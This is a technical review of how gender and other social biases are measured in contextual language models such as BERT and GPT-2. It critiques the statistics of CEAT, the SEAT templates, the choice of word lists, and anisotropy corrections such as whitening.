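All six BERT results in the table have p-values below 10⁻³⁰, including the two science/arts scores with opposite signs. The p-values are this small partly because there are so many draws. If the draws have similar weights, the standard error is roughly their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number, so ten times as many draws make it about three times smaller. BERT's science/arts score on fresh sentences was −0.07 with both 1,000 and 10,000 draws, but its p-value fell from just under 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³⁰.

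Five tests, including GPT-2's maths/arts test, were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000. Guo and Caliskan reply that effects this small would not be expected to be significant. The effects are indeed very small, with all five scores between −0.01 and 0.02, but this also means that a tester can make a negligible effect significant by taking more draws. For a word with few sentences, the extra draws only reuse the same vectors.

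The comparison with medical studies fails here because each new study has new patients, while every CEAT draw uses the same 32 words and the same model. The p-value therefore tests only whether the average effect size for these words, in this pool of comments, is exactly zero, which is almost never true. It doesn't show whether other science words or comments from another website would give the same result.

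The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far a single draw can stray from the average. BERT's average science/arts score of −0.07, with a p-value just under 10⁻⁴, implies a standard error of about 0.017. Multiplying that by the square root of 1,000, the number of draws, gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 for individual draws. If the draws follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the scores lie between −0.6 and 0.4, and more than 40% are positive. If the maths/arts scores spread out as much around their average of 0.41, about one draw in five would associate maths with women.

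Chance alone would also produce a standard deviation of about 0.5. That is how much effect sizes would vary if someone repeatedly split 16 associations at random into two sets of eight. A single science/arts score from BERT therefore contains almost no information about the direction of the bias.

#### The within-draw variance

The weights in the pooling formula have a separate problem. In a random-effects model, Vᵢ should measure the uncertainty of the effect size dᵢ. Guo and Caliskan instead define it as the variance of the target words' associations, which is the square of the denominator of dᵢ. Shrinking all of a model's associations tenfold leaves dᵢ unchanged but makes this Vᵢ a hundred times smaller.

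If the associations have a standard deviation of 0.05, Vᵢ is 0.0025. With eight words per set, the standard formula for the variance of an effect size gives 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25, plus a small term that depends on d. That is about a hundred times Vᵢ. With this Vᵢ and a variance between draws of about 0.25, all draws get nearly equal weights, so the combined score is close to a plain average.

The averages in the table should therefore be usable, but the calculation barely reflects the uncertainty from having only eight words per set. Switching to the standard formula would not fix the p-values, because the model would still divide the variance by the number of draws. With 10,000 draws, the standard error would be about 0.005, so an effect size of 0.02 would still count as significant.

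In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) criticise WEAT and a related measure on similar grounds. Both measures average the cosines for each word and then treat the averages as raw data, which hides much of the variation. In simulations, they often found apparent bias in artificial data that contained none. They propose a hierarchical model that estimates associations for single words as well as for groups, and they compare stereotyped words with neutral ones. On static embeddings, the uncertainty intervals were fairly wide and the differences between stereotyped and neutral words were not very large.

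A similar model could improve CEAT by treating sentences and words as separate sources of uncertainty. Sampling more sentences would then make the estimate for each word more precise, but testing whether the result holds for science words in general would require more words.

Resampling cannot reveal all the uncertainty in a bias score. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) points out that an association between two static vectors is more likely to be spurious if the words rarely occurred together in the training text. A significance test based only on the vectors cannot account for this, because the vectors do not record how often the words occurred together.

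### Why more contextual models have lower scores

Across all their tests, which also covered race, age and other categories, Guo and Caliskan found the highest overall bias in ELMo, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The scores varied in the reverse order, most in GPT-2 and least in ELMo. This pattern matched Ethayarajh's measurements, in which a word's vectors stayed most similar across sentences in ELMo and least similar in GPT-2. Model size and the amount of training text did not explain the pattern.

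Guo and Caliskan suggest that highly contextual models almost overfit each word's vector to the surrounding text. A word that appears in many contexts would then get very diverse vectors, which carry less of a general stereotype.

The formula for d could produce the same pattern without any change in the average stereotype. In an invented example, a model gives science words an average association of +0.1 with male words and arts words −0.1. Each sentence shifts a word's association up or down at random. These shifts don't change the average difference of 0.2 between the two sets, but they increase the standard deviation that the formula divides it by, so d shrinks.

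| Typical shift from the sentence | Standard deviation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.6 |

A lower combined effect size can therefore mean that the stereotype is weaker, or that it is equally strong on average but less consistent across sentences. The second possibility matters for an application that processes many documents, because random variation between sentences may cancel out over a large collection, leaving the average bias in place.

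The evidence for the ranking is also limited. It comes from four models that differ in architecture and training text as well as in how contextual they are. When Husse and Spitz added two more generative models, OPT and BLOOM, they no longer found a relationship between how contextual a model was and how many of its bias scores were significant.

### What the choice of corpus adds

Guo and Caliskan assume that Reddit represents naturally occurring language, but acknowledge that it also reflects its users' biases. Husse and Spitz describe those users as mostly young, male and based in the United States. Their own sample came from comments posted in 2014. Later researchers have often kept using Reddit. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) again used 10,000 random Reddit sentences per word. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation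 Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) kept the original CEAT settings when comparing CEAT scores with the behaviour of toxicity classifiers.

The corpus can affect the score because encoders copy gender from nearby words. If Reddit users often write "she" close to "science", some of that gender will probably end up in the vector for "science", even if the model has no stored stereotype about scientists. The corpus also determines which meaning of a word dominates. For example, the list of male names in the career/family test includes "Bill", and a search for it could return comments about legislation as well as men.

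Guo and Caliskan explain their negative scores this way, suggesting that some test words occur more often in contexts that contradict the stereotype. If so, BERT's score of −0.07 for science and arts partly reflects the content of the Reddit comments used as contexts. Husse and Spitz consider it unclear whether a negative score reflects the contexts or a reversed bias in the model. The same doubt applies to positive scores, since stereotypes in the comments could raise them.

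A tester could separate the model's stored associations from the effect of the text around the test words by swapping the gendered words in every comment and running the test again, as Zhao and colleagues did with their sentences for ELMo. The score would reflect the stored associations if it stayed the same, and mostly the surrounding text if it reversed.

Running one test on several corpora with the same encoder would be more direct, but none of these studies did so. Husse and Spitz suggest using Reuters news reports, European Parliament proceedings, and text the model did not see in training. Klein and colleagues used another kind of source, the Dutch reference corpus SoNaR, but only to find the gender direction.

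The source of the training text is known to affect bias in static embeddings. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak mention earlier multilingual tests in which embeddings trained on social media were less biased than those trained on Wikipedia. This is only indirect evidence about CEAT, which keeps the model the same and changes only the test sentences.

### Averaging many sentences into one vector

A tester can average a word's vectors first and compute a single bias score, instead of computing many scores and averaging them. *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) does this for BERT and four other kinds of model. It samples sentences containing each word, combines the word's vectors into one, and treats the result as a static embedding, so all the older bias measures can be applied to it.

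They first checked the quality of these embeddings by comparing their word similarities with human ratings. Taking the mean of the vectors worked better than taking the minimum or maximum of each entry, and much better than giving BERT the word without a sentence. Using more sentences also helped. On one standard set of word pairs, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.52 with a total of 10,000 sentences across all words to 0.73 with 500,000, compared with 0.69 for GloVe.

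The number of sentences also affected which layer gave the best embeddings. The lowest layers were best with few sentences, but the best layer tended to be higher as the number of sentences grew. Bommasani and colleagues explain that vectors from the higher layers vary more and so benefit more from averaging.

They reported bias only for mean vectors from 100,000 sentences, so their experiments do not show how the bias scores change with the averaging method or sentence count. The formulas suggest that the number of sentences matters. In the example with random shifts of 0.3, averaging 100 sentences per word would reduce the shifts to about 0.03 and raise d from 0.6 to about 1.9. CEAT would still give 0.6 for the same model and sentences, because it computes each effect size before averaging.

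Other formulas would show the opposite effect. Direct bias, for instance, uses absolute values, so random shifts in either direction make a neutral word look biased, and averaging over more sentences would lower the score.

#### Changes with the layer and the formula

Bommasani and colleagues did measure bias in every layer, using four formulas. For gender in the smaller BERT, the layer with the most bias depended on the formula:

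- The average cosine between neutral words and all gendered words rose steadily and peaked in the second-to-last layer.
- The difference between a neutral word's distances to the average male and female vectors was largest near the bottom and top of the model and smaller in the middle.
- The same comparison with cosines instead of distances was nearly constant across layers.

Using adjectives instead of professions as the neutral words changed the size of the scores but had little effect on these trends. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a multilingual study based on WEAT, averaged across all layers rather than choosing one, and this was the most sensitive of the methods it compared. A more sensitive method detects more associations, but its results are not necessarily more accurate.

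The formulas also disagreed about which models were most biased. These are the scores for gender and professions:

| Embedding | Direct bias | Difference in cosines | Average cosine with gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| GloVe | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.196 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.319 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.234 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.855 |

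RoBERTa has the least bias by two of the formulas and by far the most by the third. The third formula is a poor measure of gender bias because it averages a word's similarity to male and female words instead of comparing them. A model whose vectors all point in similar directions will score high even if every profession is equally close to both genders. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak similarly criticize the distance-based version of this measure for not distinguishing a group's own stereotypes from those about other groups.

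The smaller BERT model scores as more biased than the larger one on direct bias but less biased on the difference in cosines, although both formulas try to compare male with female associations. Direct bias may be less reliable here because it needs a single gender direction, and in most of the averaged embeddings the main direction explained less than 35% of the variation between male and female words. The two models' bias also changed differently from layer to layer, even though both learned from the same text. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the training data alone does not determine a model's bias, and that its architecture, training procedure or random starting values must also play a part.

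Averaging also removes the variation that CEAT was designed to measure. If a profession's vector leans strongly male in half its sentences and strongly female in the other half, its average can be neutral. Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether an averaged embedding reliably represents the original model, which never uses the average vector when it processes a sentence.

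## Why do templates, word lists and the choice of vector change the score?

One way to keep the content of Reddit comments out of a bias score is to use sentences with almost no content. May, Wang and colleagues tried this in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), two years before CEAT. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each test word into short templates such as "This is a nurse." and runs WEAT on the vectors of the whole sentences. They called the templates "semantically bleached" and hoped the score would depend only on the inserted words.

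### How SEAT works

For the career/family test, each first name goes into eight templates: "This is _", "That is _", "There is _", "Here is _", "_ is here", "_ is there", "_ is a person" and "The person's name is _". The eight male names produce 64 sentences, and so do the eight female names. Other words get templates that fit their grammar, such as "This is a _" for a singular noun or "They are _" for an adjective. BERT converts each sentence into a [CLS] vector, and the WEAT formula treats these vectors as if they were word vectors.

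Replacing single words with sentences changes the permutation test more than it changes the formula. To be significant at the 1% level, the effect size d has to exceed about 1.2 with eight words per set, but only about 0.4 with 64 sentences per set. The sentences contain the same eight names, but the test counts "This is John" and "That is John" as separate pieces of evidence. This probably explains why May and colleagues got significant results more often with sentences than with single words, even though the effect sizes tended to be smaller.

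### Mixed results from the first tests

May and colleagues ran SEAT on seven encoders. The simplest one, which averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence, had a career/family score of 1.74. The larger version of BERT scored 0.08, which was not significant. They warned against concluding that BERT was nearly free of this bias, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot rule it out.

Some of the results also looked arbitrary. The maths/arts and science/arts tests measure much the same stereotype with word sets of the same size, so their p-values should be similar. For the GloVe average, both were 10⁻⁵, the smallest value the procedure could give. BERT's were 10⁻⁵ for maths and 0.14 for science, while GPT's were 0.89 for maths and 10⁻⁴ for science. The test therefore finds a gender bias in BERT only for maths and in GPT only for science.

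Husse and Spitz traced ELMo's even stranger results to an error in the original program, which had read ELMo's character-level vectors instead of its word vectors. After they corrected this, the career/family score rose from −0.38 to 1.38. May and colleagues had taken the original results as evidence that words with similar meanings can get very different vectors. The error was specific to ELMo, so it does not explain the discrepancies in BERT and GPT.

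SEAT also included templates with some content. One test compared male and female names with words for competence and incompetence. With the same names throughout, BERT's score was −0.81 for the names and traits on their own, meaning the female names were closer to competence, 0.39 in neutral templates, and 1.17 in sentences like "John is an engineer" and "The engineer is competent". Only the last score was significant before correcting for the large number of tests, and none was afterwards. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) likewise describes SEAT's behaviour as erratic when the templates include more context.

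### What a tester has to choose

SEAT is one combination of several choices, and other researchers have made them differently:

- **Template:** neutral sentences, sentences with some content, natural text, or the word without a sentence.
- **Words for gender:** first names, or group terms such as "woman" and "man".
- **Words for the other concept:** career words, school subjects or a list of occupations.
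- **Vector:** the [CLS] vector or the vector of the test word, from an early or a late layer.

If BERT splits a word into pieces, a tester can use the vector for the first piece, the vector for the last piece or an average. The [CLS] vector also comes in more than one form. *MABEL* (2022), a paper on reducing gender bias, uses the [CLS] vector after an extra layer that squeezes every number to between −1 and 1.

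### The sentence vector and the word's own vector

In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) kept the SEAT templates but used the test word's vector from the last layer instead of the sentence vector. In "This is John", for example, they used the vector of "John" instead of [CLS]. They suspected that the sentence vector includes other information that hides some of the bias.

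One comparison of word vectors and sentence vectors tested six contextual models for gender, race and other biases. Of the 93 cases where at least one method gave a significant result, both did in 35, only the word vector did in 34, and only the sentence vector did in 24. The word vector therefore reveals many biases that the sentence vector misses, but the 24 cases found only with the sentence vector suggest that it doesn't simply understate bias.

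These are Tan and Celis's gender scores for the two sizes of BERT. A positive score indicates a stereotypical association, such as men with careers or science.

| Test | Words for gender | Smaller BERT, [CLS] | Smaller BERT, word | Larger BERT, [CLS] | Larger BERT, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career/family | names | −0.74 | 0.67 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| Career/family | group terms | −0.39 | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
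| Maths/arts | names | −0.30 | 1.29 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| Maths/arts | group terms | −0.10 | 0.98 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Science/arts | names | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Science/arts | group terms | 0.11 | 1.02 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Occupations | names | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

In the smaller model, every word-vector score is higher than the matching [CLS] score, and the two have opposite signs in four of the seven tests. A tester who used only [CLS] would find little evidence of the usual stereotypes, even though the word vectors show large effects for maths, science (with group terms) and occupations. The larger model shows no such clear pattern.

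Tan and Celis report that none of the negative scores were significant, but their one-sided test could not have found them significant. It counts how often a random division gives a higher score than the real one, so a strongly negative score always gets a p-value close to 1. In a two-sided test, −0.74 would be more than four standard deviations from zero, but that would still overstate the evidence because the 128 sentences contain only 16 names.

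The [CLS] scores are also hard to reproduce. For the career/family test with names, May and colleagues reported 0.08 for the larger BERT, while Tan and Celis reported −0.57 for a model of the same size. Husse and Spitz obtained 1.05 with cleaned-up templates and a different version of BERT. They list the original score as −0.34, presumably from another BERT version that May and colleagues tested. They describe the results as slightly diverging, but the score went from indicating a modest reversed stereotype to indicating a large stereotype in the usual direction.

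The word-vector score for the same test changed less, from 0.67 in the original to 0.47 in the replication. Across all their experiments, Husse and Spitz found smaller effects and fewer significant results with sentence vectors, and they recommend word vectors. Their best argument, which holds whatever the size of the effects, is that the WEAT lists were made for comparing words, and a word's own vector is the closest equivalent in BERT.

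### Eleven templates compared

Delobelle and colleagues tested whether different templates measure the same bias in the smaller BERT. They took two lists of 30 occupations, one stereotypically female and one stereotypically male, and drew 20 random subsets, each with ten occupations from either list. They then calculated a bias score for every subset in every template. If two templates measure the same thing, their scores should correlate strongly across the subsets.

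The eleven templates form 55 pairs. Eight are neutral templates in the style of SEAT, such as "This is the _" and "The _ is here", and a ninth is "The _ is a [MASK]". The other two, "The _ is an engineer" and "The _ is a nurse with superior technical skills", have obvious content and served as controls.

| | [CLS] vector | Word's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest correlation | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| Highest correlation | 0.78 | 0.97 |
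| Pairs with a significant correlation | 20 of 55 | 34 of 55 |

With the [CLS] vector, even neutral templates can give conflicting bias scores. Scores from "The _ is a person" and "It is the _" had a correlation of −0.48, so sets of occupations that looked more biased in one template tended to look less biased in the other. "There is the _" and "The _ is there" contain the same words, yet their scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07).

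The word's own vector gave much more consistent results. Its weakest correlations mostly involved the [MASK] template or one of the two controls. The engineer and nurse templates correlated at 0.56 with each other, but neither correlated significantly with the [MASK] template (0.29 and −0.14). Using the word vector therefore reduces the template's influence but does not remove it.

These correlations compare how templates rank the subsets and don't measure the size of the scores. Two templates could both show a strong bias in every subset and still correlate weakly, because different occupations contribute most to each template's score. They could also correlate at 0.97 while one gives much higher scores than the other. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using a single template to rank occupations or lists of them, but weaker evidence that the choice of template changes whether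 BERT shows a gender bias at all. SEAT pools all its templates into one score, which hides any differences between them.

#### Six ways to read the vector

Delobelle and colleagues used the same subsets to compare six ways of obtaining a vector. Four of them used the test word:

- its first piece, in a template
- the average of its pieces, in a template
- the average of its pieces, without a template
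- the average of its pieces over the first four layers, without a template

These four correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.90. The highest correlation was between the first piece and the average of all pieces in a template, which fits Husse and Spitz's finding that how word pieces are handled makes no apparent difference. The choice of layer mattered more. Scores from the first four layers correlated at 0.72 with those from the first piece in the last layer, although the two methods also differ in whether they use a template.

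Scores from the [CLS] vector in a template correlated at only 0.45 to 0.59 with scores from the four word-based methods. Their correlation with scores from the [CLS] vector of the same words without a template was 0.32, which was not significant. If the templates were neutral, adding them should have made little difference.

### Why a neutral template is not neutral

A template can be free of gendered words and still change what the model expects in the slot. Delobelle and colleagues measured this by hiding the slot and comparing BERT's predictions with those for "This is the _". They used relative entropy, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical:

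D = the sum over all words x of P(x in the template) × ln(P(x in the template) / P(x in "This is the _"))

D was 0.70 for "That is the _", which means that the words BERT rates as likely there are typically about twice as probable as in "This is the _" (e^0.70 ≈ 2). For "The _ is a person", D was 2.35, or a factor of about ten. D reached 4.70 and 5.02 for the controls, the engineer and nurse templates. The neutral templates are therefore closer to "This is the _" than the controls are, but they are not interchangeable.

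The differences were smaller when the comparison covered only gendered words such as "woman" and "brother". D was then at most 0.22 for the eight neutral templates, 1.49 for the engineer template and 0.72 for the nurse template. However, templates with similar predictions can still have different bias scores. "There is the _" and "The _ is there" were both close to "This is the _" on gendered words (0.06 and 0.14), but these are the two templates whose [CLS] scores were unrelated.

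Grammar is part of the explanation. The [CLS] vector can reflect whether a sentence is singular or plural, where the test word appears and how many other words surround it. These features can affect the score because SEAT has to adapt its templates to each word. "Caress" appears in "This is a caress" and "These are caresses", while "freedom" has no plural and appears in "This is freedom". The family list includes "parents", "children" and "cousins", and the career list includes "management". If the two lists produce different proportions of singular and plural sentences, a name's similarity to them can depend partly on grammar.

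Templates also differ in how often and in what contexts people use them. "Here is the _" may often introduce an object or a piece of news, while people rarely need to write "The _ is a person". May and colleagues suggest that small differences in how common the templates are, and in how they interact with the inserted words, could make the sentences for one concept less alike. They also consider that cosine similarity may be unsuitable for these encoders.

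The [CLS] vector is especially sensitive because it was trained on next-sentence prediction, which does not require the vector to encode the noun in "This is the nurse" precisely. The masked-word task ties the vector at the position of "nurse" more closely to that word. RoBERTa's developers dropped next-sentence prediction, so RoBERTa's equivalent of [CLS] is no better suited to the test. ModernBERT's developers later dropped the task too.

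### How word lists change the result

In the career/family rows of the table of Tan and Celis's scores, the word-vector score for the smaller BERT was 0.67 with first names and 0.09 with group terms such as "man" and "woman". The model, the career and family words and the type of vector were the same, but the first score suggests a moderate bias and the second almost none. For science and arts, however, group terms gave the higher score (1.02 compared with 0.72).

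Tests that use first names measure something slightly different from tests that use group terms, because a name also carries information about age, religion and ethnicity. Husse and Spitz describe many of the names in the standard lists as old-fashioned. They recommend group terms for gender tests because these work about as well as names and bring in fewer other associations. For race, they prefer names because there are few suitable single-word group terms.

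The choice of occupation words can also affect the score. Delobelle and colleagues' list of stereotypically female occupations includes "model", "server" and "host", which have other common meanings. In a neutral template such as "The server is there", "server" could mean a waiter or a computer, so its score may partly reflect BERT's associations with computers. A longer sentence would make the meaning clear, but it would also add other content.

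*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and some gave no clear reason for their choice of words. Some lists contained stereotypes. For example, one list for "domestic work" included "mom" and "mum", so using it to test whether a model associates women with domestic work would be partly circular.

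Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies. They trained static embeddings on each set of reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to a group of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for the history and biography reviews. Some lists showed no clear difference between the genres and others showed a large one, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which published list they chose.

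They also measured how well pairs of lists separate the two concepts they are meant to represent. To calculate a coherence score from 0 to 1, they ranked the whole vocabulary along the line between two lists and compared the average ranks of each list's words. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia articles, a pair of "female" and "male" lists with words such as "sister" and "mother" against "brother" and "father" scored 0.91. Another pair with the same labels but rarer words, including "countrywoman" and "sororal" against "countryman" and "fraternal", scored only 0.38, which means it barely defines a gender difference in that embedding.

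Methods that use a gender direction also depend on how the words are paired. Antoniak and Mimno kept the gendered words of Bolukbasi and colleagues but shuffled the pairs, so that "he" might no longer be matched with "she", and the single dominant direction disappeared. WEAT does not depend on pairing, because it averages over each word list.

Most of this evidence comes from static embeddings, which Antoniak and Mimno chose because they are easier to analyse. They expect the findings to extend to contextual models, and the scores for BERT with names and group terms support this. They also cite Sedoc and Ungar (2019), who found that names and pronouns can produce different bias directions in contextual vectors, and that the direction sometimes represents age instead of gender.

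In the static embeddings that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak tested, some words lay closer to the attributes of the opposite stereotype, so adding or dropping a few words can change the average of a short list. Longer lists would help with this part of the problem. The permutation test does not detect this sensitivity to word choice, because it only reshuffles the words already on the list. Antoniak and Mimno therefore recommend repeating a measurement with several different lists for the same concept.

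## How does the geometry of the vectors distort similarity scores?

Anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, is one reason to doubt cosine-based bias scores for encoders like BERT. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors. An average near 0 means the vectors spread out evenly, and an average near 1 means almost all of them point the same way.

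A high average cosine can distort a bias score, depending on what makes the cosines high and whether that cause affects all the test words equally.

### A few dimensions control the cosine

The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term for each dimension, that is, each entry of the vectors:

contribution of dimension i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to cosine similarity, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If all 768 dimensions of BERT contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the average cosine. In the second-to-last layer, a single dimension, which they call a "rogue dimension", accounted for 88%. In word2vec and GloVe, no dimension accounted for more than about 10%.

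A rogue dimension is fairly harmless if its value is large but nearly the same for every token, because it adds about the same amount to every cosine and leaves the comparisons between words intact. If its value varies a lot, it also determines which words look similar. To tell the two cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimensions and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions explained.

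| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top dimension | Variation explained without top dimension | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| BERT, layer 12 (final) | 0.37 | 69% | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 (final) | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (final) | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |

BERT has the lowest average cosines in the table, but one dimension accounts for most of the differences between its cosines. In GPT-2, the top dimension mostly adds a constant to the cosines, and the next two dimensions cause the distortion. The average cosine is therefore a poor guide to how distorted a model's similarities are.

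The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. They affect the cosines much more than the models' word predictions, although this difference is smaller in BERT's final layer than in GPT-2's. The word lists in bias tests contain no full stops, so these dimensions may vary less among test words than among random tokens.

A handful of dimensions also caused some of the apparent sensitivity to context in the upper layers. Ethayarajh had found that a word's vectors in different contexts become less similar to one another in higher layers. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five dimensions, vectors of the same word were consistently similar in every layer of every model they tested.

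### When a shared component changes the bias score

The WEAT example in the first section, where "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (0, 1), can show when such a dimension matters. If every vector gets a third entry of 3, "he" becomes (1, 0, 3) and the target word "physics" becomes (0.80, 0.60, 3). The cosine between them rises from 0.80 to 0.98, and the cosine between "physics" and "she" rises from 0.60 to 0.96. The cosine between "he" and "she", which were at right angles, rises from 0 to 0.90.

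The table shows the association s of each target word with different third entries.

| Target word | No third entry | Third entry is 3 for every word | Third entry is 3 for "he" and the arts words, 1 for "she" and the science words |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | +0.20 | +0.020 | +0.050 |
| chemistry | +0.68 | +0.068 | +0.245 |
| poetry | −0.20 | −0.020 | +0.110 |
| dance | −0.68 | −0.068 | +0.043 |
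| **Effect size d** | **1.76** | **1.76** | **0.87** |

When every word has the same third entry, all the associations shrink to a tenth of their size. The effect size d stays the same because its denominator shrinks by the same factor. Strong anisotropy therefore does not always distort the effect size.

In the last column, the third entry is larger for some words than for others. "Poetry" and "dance" share the larger value with "he", so they now lie closer to "he" than to "she", and d falls by half. If the larger value were 5 instead of 3, d would be −0.92, which would suggest a reversed stereotype.

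The uneven entry has this effect because it differs both between "he" and "she" and between the science and arts words. If it differed only between "he" and "she", it would shift all four associations by about the same amount, and the shift would mostly cancel when WEAT subtracts one group's mean from the other's. A dimension that tracks position could distort a real test in this way if words on some lists started sentences more often than words on others.

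### How whitening works

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred correction is standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It brought cosine similarities closer to human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, apply a stronger correction called whitening, which also removes correlations between dimensions. The formula for the whitened vector z is

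z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, and μ is the mean of a large reference sample of vectors. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each dimension varies in that sample and how the dimensions vary together. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean, which removes whatever all the vectors share.
2. Find a set of perpendicular directions along which the sample varies without correlation.
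3. Divide the vector's component in each direction by the sample's standard deviation in that direction.
4. Convert the result back to the original axes.

If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, whitening shrinks the first component tenfold and stretches the second tenfold. Afterwards, the sample varies equally in every direction. Ono and colleagues add 0.001 to each variance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, which limits the stretching to a factor of about 32.

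### WEAT before and after whitening

Ono and colleagues ran the ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Three of the tests cover gender, three cover race, one covers age, one covers illness, and two compare pleasant and unpleasant things, such as musical instruments and weapons. The models are word2vec, GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, the generative model GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained with SimCSE, a method that spreads sentence vectors apart.

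For the contextual models, they averaged each word's final-layer vectors over up to 20 sentences, following Bommasani and colleagues. The sentences came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They estimated the whitening transformation for these models using up to 100,000 sentences from the same collection.

Whitening reduced the average cosine between random vectors from 0.821 to 0.002 in BERT and from 0.997 to 0.001 in GPT-2. This drop largely follows from the method, because whitening centres the vectors on zero and makes them vary equally in all directions, which brings their average cosine close to zero. BERT's starting value is much higher than the 0.37 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in the same layer, possibly because the two studies sampled their vectors differently. Averaging over several tokens, for example, removes much of what distinguishes individual vectors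 and so raises their cosines.

Of the 70 bias results, 22 changed significance. Twelve were significant only before whitening and ten only after it. Eight of the twelve that disappeared were on race tests, including all three race results for BERT. These are the gender scores, with an asterisk where the significance changed:

| Model | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|
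| GloVe | 1.72 → 1.63 | 1.28 → 1.27 | 1.09 → 0.94 |
| word2vec | 1.89 → 1.81 | 0.97 → 0.09* | 1.14 → 0.59* |
| BERT | 0.99 → 1.21 | 1.54 → 1.51 | 0.48 → 1.15* |
| RoBERTa | 1.44 → 1.17 | 0.03 → 0.68 | −0.28 → 0.50 |
| GPT-2 | 0.30 → 0.59 | −0.58 → 0.69 | −0.54 → 0.81 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 1.55 → 1.12 | 0.47 → 1.18* | 0.59 → 0.98* |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 1.61 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.70 |

Whitening barely changed BERT's maths/arts score but more than doubled its science/arts score. Before whitening, a tester would have concluded that BERT associates maths with men but found no significant evidence that it associates science with men. After whitening, both associations are large and significant.

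Counting changes in significance misses some of the largest shifts. GPT-2's maths/arts score went from −0.58 to 0.69, but Ono and colleagues classify it as stable because neither score was significant. They report that 29 of the 70 results either changed significance or moved by more than 0.5. That count excludes results that were non-significant both times. Their full table shows that six of those also moved by more than 0.5, which brings the total to 35, or half of all the results.

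### Is the whitened score more accurate?

The best evidence for whitening comes from human ratings of how similar two words are. For BERT, whitening raised the correlation between cosine similarities and these ratings from 0.56 to 0.66 on one standard set of word pairs and from 0.41 to 0.47 on another. GPT-2 improved much more, from 0.26 to 0.62 on the first set. WEAT also compares words, so these gains make it more plausible that whitening improves bias scores too. This evidence is indirect, though, because a general improvement across word pairs does not show that the small differences between male and female associations have become more accurate.

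On sentence pairs, whitening lowered BERT's correlation with human ratings from 0.633 to 0.578. Both SimCSE models also got worse, while RoBERTa stayed about the same. These results are a reason to be cautious about whitening in tests like SEAT that compare sentence vectors, although Ono and colleagues recommend it there too.

They also argue that whitening restores associations that any good test should find. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 significantly associated musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones only after whitening. But in SimCSE-RoBERTa, whitening reduced the same association from 1.47 to 0.15. By the same argument, the original score was better for that model.

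An earlier result on generative models supports the idea that geometry can hide bias. In *VAST*, a study centred on GPT-2, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) removed structure from the vectors that was unrelated to meaning. Eight of the ten WEAT tests then gave more stereotypical results. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, six of GPT-2's ten scores rose.

The relationship between a model's anisotropy and how much its scores changed is weak, although the most anisotropic models should change the most if anisotropy caused the changes. RoBERTa's average cosine was 0.954, yet only one of its ten results changed significance, compared with five for BERT. That low count partly reflects the significance threshold, since four of RoBERTa's scores moved by more than 0.5. Word2vec's changes are harder to explain because its average cosine was only 0.059, yet five of its scores moved by more than 0.5, as many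 as in BERT, and its maths/arts bias almost vanished. Its agreement with human word ratings hardly changed.

Whitening removes a shared component and also rescales every direction to the same variance, which may be why it affects word2vec so much. Directions that barely varied in the original vectors now count as much as the others. Some of these may contain useful distinctions that higher-variance directions had obscured, while others may be mostly noise. The bias score alone does not show whether whitening has amplified useful distinctions or noise.

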